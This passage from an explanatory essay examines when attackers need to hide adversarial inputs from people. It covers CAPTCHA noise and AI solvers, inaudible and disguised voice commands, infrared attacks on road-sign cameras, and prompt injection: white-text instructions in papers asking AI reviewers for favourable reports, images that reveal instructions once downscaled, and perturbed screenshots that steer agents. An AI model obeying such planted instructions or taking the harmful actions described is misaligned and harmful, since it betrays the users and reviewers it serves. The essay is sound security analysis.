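Timing favours the CAPTCHA designer, but not the owner of a cloaked photograph. Each challenge only has to work until one visitor has answered it, so it doesn't matter if a better model can read the picture a year later. When a new solver appears, the designer can generate the next pictures to defeat it. Osadchy and colleagues add that the designer knows all the correct answers, whereas a solver that wants to train on noisy pictures has to pay people to label them.

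The solver's owner could also pay people to solve the CAPTCHAs. Osadchy and colleagues call these relay attacks, and say they are cheap and very hard to stop. Adversarial noise is no defence, because hired workers can read any picture that visitors can.

### From noise to new puzzles

In *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023), Xu, Yan and colleagues called adversarial examples "an ideal solution" to the conflict between security and ease of use. According to a later survey, *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), research on adversarial CAPTCHAs has spread from distorted characters to object recognition and puzzles that require reasoning.

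There is little evidence that commercial services have adopted such noise. DeepCAPTCHA was a proof of concept, and the grain in a real test's photograph could be deliberate noise or just the result of a poor camera. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) collected 1,000 reCAPTCHA challenges from various websites and traced many of their models' errors to squares that show only a small part of an object, which can cause errors without any added noise.

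In 2024, a program built by Plesner and colleagues solved 100% of reCAPTCHAv2's image challenges, up from 68% to 71% for earlier programs. They found no significant difference in how many challenges people and programs had to solve to get through. Their program used image-recognition models, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb note that it learned one of the two main kinds of challenge from about 14,000 labelled pictures.

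Solvers no longer need that preparation. Sivakorn and Gottlieb passed 463 of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions (92.6%) using free, general-purpose models on an ordinary laptop, without training them for the task. The successful sessions took a median of 57 seconds. On the collected challenges, the same models found exactly the right squares only 58% of the time for one kind of puzzle and 43.5% for the other. The models did better live partly because a session can include many challenges, and partly because reCAPTCHA accepts some imperfect answers. It has to accept them because people disagree about, for example, whether a motorcycle's rider counts as part of the motorcycle, and programs benefit from that leniency too.

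General AI systems that operate a web browser have also caught up quickly. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) reported that the best of them performed far below people on a varied set of puzzles. By February 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, considered the barrier effectively collapsed. Leading models solved one picture-selection task every time and a more complicated task, completing a row in a grid, 80% to 90% of the time.

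Some kinds of CAPTCHA are harder for models to solve. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 18 kinds and found that they could solve recognition tasks about as cheaply and quickly as people, but struggled to click a precise spot, keep track of an order or count objects in a cluttered picture. When the team rebuilt an animal-selection task to require precise clicking and counting, the best models' success rate fell from over 95% to zero.

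Liu and colleagues designed 27 new kinds of interactive puzzle, some of which reveal the answer only over several steps. They report that the models tested solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles, while people in a small study solved nearly all of them. A website can also check how a visitor reached the answer. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of simulated CAPTCHA, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90%. Eight of the ten kinds could also check for a plausible sequence of clicks and drags. With that check turned on, Opus 4.6's average on those eight fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model scored 45%. Newer models may do better, and a simulation lacks many of the signals a real service uses.

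### Does perturbation still separate people from programs?

Ordinary distortion no longer stops automated solvers. Four of the models that Song and colleagues tested transcribed distorted text correctly every time. This result may not apply to noise computed to mislead a model, which the recent solver tests did not set out to measure.

There is some reason to think perturbations could still protect CAPTCHAs. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) reports that perturbations covering a whole picture can disrupt multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, even when the attacker computed the perturbations on other models. This worked on both open and proprietary models. But a CAPTCHA has to do more than disrupt a model once, because a solver can clean the picture, try another model or ask for a new challenge. Solvers could also use the image-editing models that now remove artists'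 cloaks.

A CAPTCHA designer can add much more noise than an artist would accept, because visitors only have to read the picture once. It is an open question whether any amount of noise would stop current solvers and still let nearly all human visitors through. Settling it would require a test with both people and programs.

Designers can also confuse models with pictures that people can see are strange. In *IllusionCAPTCHA*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2025) build tests from visual illusions and report that these deceived language models 100% of the time while remaining easy for people.

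## Hidden commands: when a bystander could step in

Someone sitting beside a smart speaker may well interfere with an attack on it, unlike a website visitor solving a CAPTCHA, who has no reason to interfere with its noise. The same sound reaches the speaker and its owner, so if a strange voice tells the speaker to unlock the front door, the owner can cancel the command or unplug the speaker. Researchers have therefore looked for commands that a voice assistant will carry out but that people nearby don't understand or don't hear.

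In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought this attack might require a non-suspicious input, such as a voicemail or a television advertisement with a command hidden inside it. But they noted that this is only true if somebody is present and listening, and the assistant doesn't answer aloud. They argued that an attacker who doesn't mind the assistant announcing its action would have little reason to mind the command sounding odd.

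### Noise that a phone takes for speech

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) took ordinary spoken commands and removed much of what people use to understand speech but a recogniser does not need. They played the results to two smartphones from about three metres away, over background noise, and paid people online to write down what they heard.

| Command | Phones recognised it: plain | Phones recognised it: disguised | People understood it: plain | People understood it: disguised |
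|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

An attacker can badly misjudge how well a command is disguised. The researchers thought their disguised version of the third command, "call 911", was unintelligible, but they already knew what it said. Listeners understood it more often than the plain version.

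Disguising the command "turn on airplane mode" made the phones less likely to respond, so the disguise helps only if somebody is likely to intervene. Let r be the probability that someone within earshot would stop the attack if they understood the command. The plain command then succeeds with probability 0.75 × (1 − 0.69r) and the disguised one with probability 0.45 × (1 − 0.24r). The disguised command is more likely to succeed only when r is above about 0.73, so an attacker who can wait until the owner goes out does better with the plain one.

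Carlini and colleagues also built commands from scratch for CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose workings they knew in full. Sphinx recognised one of these commands in 82 of 100 attempts, from half a metre away in a quiet room. Only one of 377 transcriptions by listeners had the right meaning, although the listeners knew they were hearing speech, could replay it and earned a bonus for correct answers. In another test, the team put a disguised command between two ordinary spoken sentences, and only 24% of listeners tried to write it down.

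The remaining listeners could hear the command but presumably took it for noise. The researchers compare the sound to white noise, which might pass unnoticed beside a busy road but would startle someone in a quiet bedroom. A listener who hears a hiss and doesn't connect it with the phone has no reason to act, so making the command unintelligible matters more to the attacker than making it inaudible.

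Even if very few listeners can understand a hidden command, someone probably will if the attacker broadcasts it widely enough. If one listener in 377 understands the command, and it reaches one listener in each of 1,000 homes, there is about a 93% chance that at least one of them will understand it. A warning from that listener could end a long campaign, but it may come too late for the other 999 homes.

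The attacker doesn't need an existing recording either, so listeners may have no original to compare the sound with. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) reports that some meaningless strings of word-like sounds triggered commands, and that no listener heard a command in any of those strings.

These older disguises work poorly on newer systems. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) repeated two of the attacks, and Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana recognised only a few of the sounds when they were played through the air. The survey attributes this partly to companies making their assistants less sensitive to noisy sound, to prevent accidental activation. It also found that the supposedly unintelligible commands scored above 0.5 on average on a standard measure of intelligibility, so people might make out some of the words.

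### A command inside ordinary speech or music

The closest equivalent of the panda is a small change to an existing recording. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of the speech-to-text network DeepSpeech. They chose ten false transcripts for each of 100 speech recordings. For every false transcript, they found a perturbation of the recording that made the network return exactly that transcript.

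They measured a sound by its largest single value, in decibels, and compared the perturbation with the recording:

dBₓ(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x), where dB(x) = maxᵢ 20·log₁₀(xᵢ).

This is the p = ∞ norm on a logarithmic scale, so as a proxy for what people notice it has the same weakness. The average was −31 dB, so the recording's peak was about 35 times as high as the perturbation's. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and someone talking. The loudest perturbations were around −15 dB, or a little over a sixth of the recording's peak. For clips of classical music, the average was −20 dB. The researchers invite readers to listen for themselves but don't report testing the clips on listeners.

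They could also make the network transcribe speech as silence. Someone who wants to keep a recording out of automatic transcripts has to alter that recording and can't choose a different one. But the intended listeners are allies, like the boxing fans, and would put up with a hiss.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) replaced the crude norm with a model of hearing. A loud sound makes quieter ones close to it in pitch and time hard to hear, so the attacker can hide more noise there. The method computes a hearing threshold H(t, k) for each moment t and frequency k of the original and tries to keep the change D(t, k) below it:

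D(t, k) ≤ H(t, k) + λ,

where λ is the number of decibels by which the attacker is willing to exceed the threshold.

This limit makes the attack measurably harder. Without it, after 500 rounds of computation, the recogniser made errors amounting to about 2% of the words in the hidden command. With λ at 20 dB the figure was 36%, and with λ at zero it passed 100%, which is possible because the recogniser can also insert extra words. More computation removed most of these errors, so the limit mainly increased the computing time the attack needed. Given up to 5,000 rounds, at least 91 of 100 attempts produced a perfect transcript at each of the three settings tested, including zero.

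The study then tested 22 listeners in a soundproofed room with headphones. Their transcripts had an error rate of 12.59% on the original recordings and 12.61% on the altered ones, and none of them understood a hidden command. The alterations were often still audible, however. In a second test, 27 listeners normally rated the originals higher in quality than the altered clips, although one recording of birdsong sounded almost the same in both versions.

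According to the study, a bystander in a real attack has no original recording for comparison, and the attacker can usually choose the starting sound and should prefer music or birdsong to speech. The command therefore has to sound like an ordinary recording, which makes it a non-suspicious input. An exception would be somebody tampering with a broadcaster's own programme, because the producers know how it should sound.

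Both teams also fed their files straight into the recogniser and assumed that it would receive the sound perfectly. In a living room, the loudspeaker, the echo and the microphone all change the signal, and a perturbation may need to be louder to survive those changes. The careful listening tests therefore don't show what a bystander would notice in an attack that worked when played over a loudspeaker.

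### Sound too high to hear

Ultrasound avoids the problem of disguise, because people can't hear it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used it to send commands to 16 models of phone, watch, computer, speaker and car. The attack relies on a flaw in microphones, whose output is not exactly proportional to the sound that reaches them. If the incoming sound is s, the output is roughly

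A·s + B·s².

Suppose s is an ultrasonic tone whose strength rises and falls with a spoken command, m. The squared term then contains a part proportional to (1 + m)² = 1 + 2m + m². Because of the 2m term, the command reappears at its normal pitch inside the microphone, although nobody in the room has heard it. The device filters out the remaining ultrasound and passes the command to the speech recogniser.

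Nearly all the devices accepted the commands, but only from 2 to 175 centimetres away, depending on the model. An Amazon Echo responded from 165 centimetres. In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Song and Mittal (2017) sent commands to an Android phone and an Echo from two to three metres away. Background noise also interfered. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise but only 30% of the time with street noise.

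More power would extend the range, but it can also reveal the attack. *Light Commands* (2020), which describes a laser attack on voice assistants, explains that a powerful ultrasonic loudspeaker distorts sound in the same way as the microphone, so the hidden command becomes audible in the room. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem at two of their settings, where the transmitter made a noise like crickets. The need to stay inaudible therefore limits the attacker's range, whereas an audible command could be shouted from across the room.

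### When the assistant answers aloud

Zhang and colleagues admit that a lit screen or a spoken answer may expose their attack, and suggest that the attacker first use commands to dim the screen and turn down the volume. Carlini and colleagues had considered warning signals as a defence. They found that a beep was hard for an attacker to mask, but expected owners to learn to ignore beeps, vibrations and lights.

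Some Echo commands require a spoken confirmation, but this was not a reliable barrier in 2022. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an Echo would carry out commands played through its own loudspeaker. According to Schneier, in *Hacking Alexa through Alexa’s Speech*, the attacker could get past the confirmation by supplying the "yes" as well. If the owner is out, the attacker doesn't need to hide the sound. Amazon has since fixed some of the weaknesses.

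The 2018 objection is right that most commands lead to something a person in the room can notice, but wrong that the assistant's reply reveals as much as the command. The reply usually comes after the assistant has acted, when the owner can relock a door but can't take back a message or undo a visit to a malicious website. The reply is also ambiguous, because voice assistants sometimes respond to a television or a misheard word. An owner who hears an unexpected "OK" may blame the device, whereas a stranger's voice giving orders leaves little doubt of an attack. An attacker can therefore have a reason to hide the command even when the assistant answers.

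How strong that reason is depends on the product. If the assistant replies in a full sentence, the owner learns what has happened, but some assistants let owners choose a chime instead, which reveals only that something has happened. The tests described here predate the versions of these assistants that companies have rebuilt around large language models. A newer recogniser may respond differently to strange sounds, but the attacker's choice remains much the same. An attacker can use any sound when nobody is home, but when somebody is, the command has to be unintelligible or sound innocent, and its effect has to be quick, quiet or hard to reverse.

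### Light that drivers cannot see

A road sign is a harder test for the 2018 claim, because the attacker cannot choose which sign stands at a junction. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) pointed an infrared laser at road signs. People can't see infrared light, so a bystander sees no change to the sign. Some cameras on self-driving cars can detect it, because they lack the filter that ordinary cameras use to block it. The reflected light adds a pattern to the sign in the camera's image, which causes the car's model to misread the sign.

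Here the attacker makes an undetectable change to a starting point they did not choose. They could knock the sign down instead, but other drivers would soon notice. Infrared light affects only vehicles with suitable cameras and leaves no mark when the attacker switches it off. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) built a near-infrared display that an attacker can trigger remotely and tested it on two signs and 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. An attacker could in principle use such a device to target one car and leave the next alone, which they could not do by knocking the sign down.

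An attack that lasts longer can affect more cars even if it succeeds much less often. Suppose a fallen sign affects every self-driving car but lasts one hour, and a hidden device works for a week before anyone finds it. The hidden device affects more cars if it succeeds more than about 0.6% of the time (1/168). That figure ignores the cost of the device and the risk of leaving it by the road. It also assumes that nobody investigates the first accident, although investigators would be more interested in a car that ran a visible stop sign than in one that drove past a fallen sign.

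An imperceptible change to a stop sign can work against the attacker if someone is supervising the car. Passers-by are unlikely to notice the change and report it, but the person at the wheel can still read the sign and brake if the car doesn't slow down. If the attacker had removed the sign instead, that person might not know that the car should stop.

The attack also depends on the camera, so a filter that blocks infrared light would stop it. Kühr and colleagues propose such filters as a defence. Sato and colleagues report that software can detect 96% of their attacks from the physical properties of the reflections. Neither defence requires a model that resists small perturbations in general.

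Kühr and colleagues also built a visible version of their display to get around the limitations of the infrared one, so an attacker has an alternative if infrared stops working, as Gilmer and colleagues would have predicted. But the visible display lacks the advantages that made the attack worth hiding. An attacker who only wants a crash doesn't need invisibility, but one who wants to affect selected cars at the same junction for weeks probably does. The second case is one of the closest matches to the 2018 definition, although the evidence comes from researchers' experiments, not from crimes.

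### Instructions in white text

In the infrared attack, the model makes a mistake about what is on the sign. The ultrasonic attack conceals a message from people, but the recogniser transcribes it correctly once the microphone has turned the ultrasound into ordinary speech. According to the psychoacoustic study, such attacks are therefore not adversarial examples.

Concealed messages matter more now that people use language models to read documents and web pages for them. A model receives its user's request and the document as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction in the document as if the user had given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

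In July 2025, journalists reported finding hidden instructions in research papers that scientists had posted online before peer review. The instructions told any AI system reviewing the paper to write a favourable report. They were in white text on a white page or in tiny type, so a person reading the page would not notice them, but a program that extracted the text would still pick them up.

The authors were hiding the text from human reviewers, editors and other readers. A visible request for praise would have drawn ridicule and given the editor a reason to reject the paper. Even after one paper was online, discovery led a co-author to call the practice inappropriate and say that the team would withdraw it. Another author defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who secretly left their work to AI. But a request for a harmless telltale phrase would have worked as well as a trap,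 without benefiting the author.

Even with the text hidden, the instruction seems unlikely to be worth the risk. Suppose it raises the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points, and that exposure would harm the author ten times as much as acceptance would help. The instruction is then worth including only if the risk of exposure is below 2%. Anyone who selects the text on the page or copies it into another program can find the white words, and they remain there for as long as the paper is online. The authors needed strict concealment, but white text fooled only people who weren't checking.

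### Pictures that carry instructions

Pictures can carry hidden instructions in two ways. The first, which security researchers demonstrated against AI products in 2025, takes advantage of the way many services shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. An attacker can prepare a picture that looks normal to the user at full size but contains a legible instruction once it is shrunk. As with ultrasound, an automatic conversion step reveals the message, and the model then reads it correctly. Showing users the picture that the model receives would let them see the instruction.

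The other way to hide a command is with a true perturbation. Some AI agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and deciding where to click. In 2025, researchers showed that they could alter a picture, such as a desktop background or an image in a social media post, so that an agent with that picture on its screen would take harmful actions. The altered picture contains a computed pattern that means nothing to a person, and no writing at any size. The model's response to that pattern is the same general kind of error as in the panda example.

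In both cases the attacker is hiding from the user, who might defeat the attack by not uploading a strange picture or by quickly stopping an agent that had opened one. But the attacker normally chooses the picture, and the user has never seen an earlier version to compare it with. A busy abstract wallpaper would hide even a large perturbation. As with Jerry's picture on Facebook, the input only has to look unsuspicious.

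### Does concealed text answer the 2018 claim?

The hidden instructions in research papers come surprisingly close to meeting Gilmer and colleagues' definition. An author who wants a particular paper accepted has to submit that paper, so the starting point is fixed, much as it is with a wedding photograph. On a printed page, nobody could tell the version with white text from the version without it, even side by side. The author also had a strong reason to avoid being noticed. These were real attempts to influence real reviews, unlike most of the scenarios in the literature on perturbations.

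One can also argue that the model makes a mistake, since a reviewing system should not follow instructions from the paper it is reviewing. The model reads the text correctly but follows the wrong party's instructions.

That last point is the main reason to keep such cases apart from the 2018 claim. Gilmer and colleagues were questioning defences that keep a model's answer stable when its input changes slightly. Those defences would not help against white text. To a program that extracts text, an added sentence is a large, clear change, and a more accurate program would read it more reliably. Treating the document as material to assess and never as a source of orders would help, as would comparing what the program extracts with what a person sees. Gilmer and colleagues also warned that if an attacker can succeed without making the model mislabel anything, studying adversarial examples may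 miss what matters for that system's security.

On balance, concealed text does not refute the narrow claim, because that claim was about perturbations that cause a model to misclassify its input. It does count against concluding from the 2018 paper that attackers on AI systems seldom need to hide from people. The altered screenshots are a better test of the narrow claim, since the model does err, but they do not refute it either, again because the attacker can choose the picture.

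### When nobody supervises the agent

All this assumes that a person sees the document or picture. Companies increasingly want agents to browse, buy and answer email without anyone watching, which gives attackers less reason to hide their instructions. If only agents will open a page, its owner can write the instruction in plainly visible text. Hiding it could even make it easier to catch, since a filter can detect text that a page contains but doesn't display. White text on a white background is also hard to explain innocently if somebody finds it later, whereas a visible instruction may pass for clumsy writing.

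Other people may still come across the instruction. If an attacker posts it in the comments on somebody else's website, a moderator or visitor could report it. An emailed instruction might be seen by the recipient before the agent opens the message. Concealment protects the attack until an agent reads the instruction, so its value depends on how long that takes and how many people see the page or email first.

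Many agents also ask their user to approve a payment or a message before sending it. Like the smart speaker's spoken reply, the request shows the user what the agent is doing, however well the attacker has hidden the instruction, but it comes before the action, so the user can still prevent it. The attacker then has to make the action look ordinary, for example by changing the account number on an invoice the user was expecting to pay. Approval requests provide no protection if the user approves them all without reading them.
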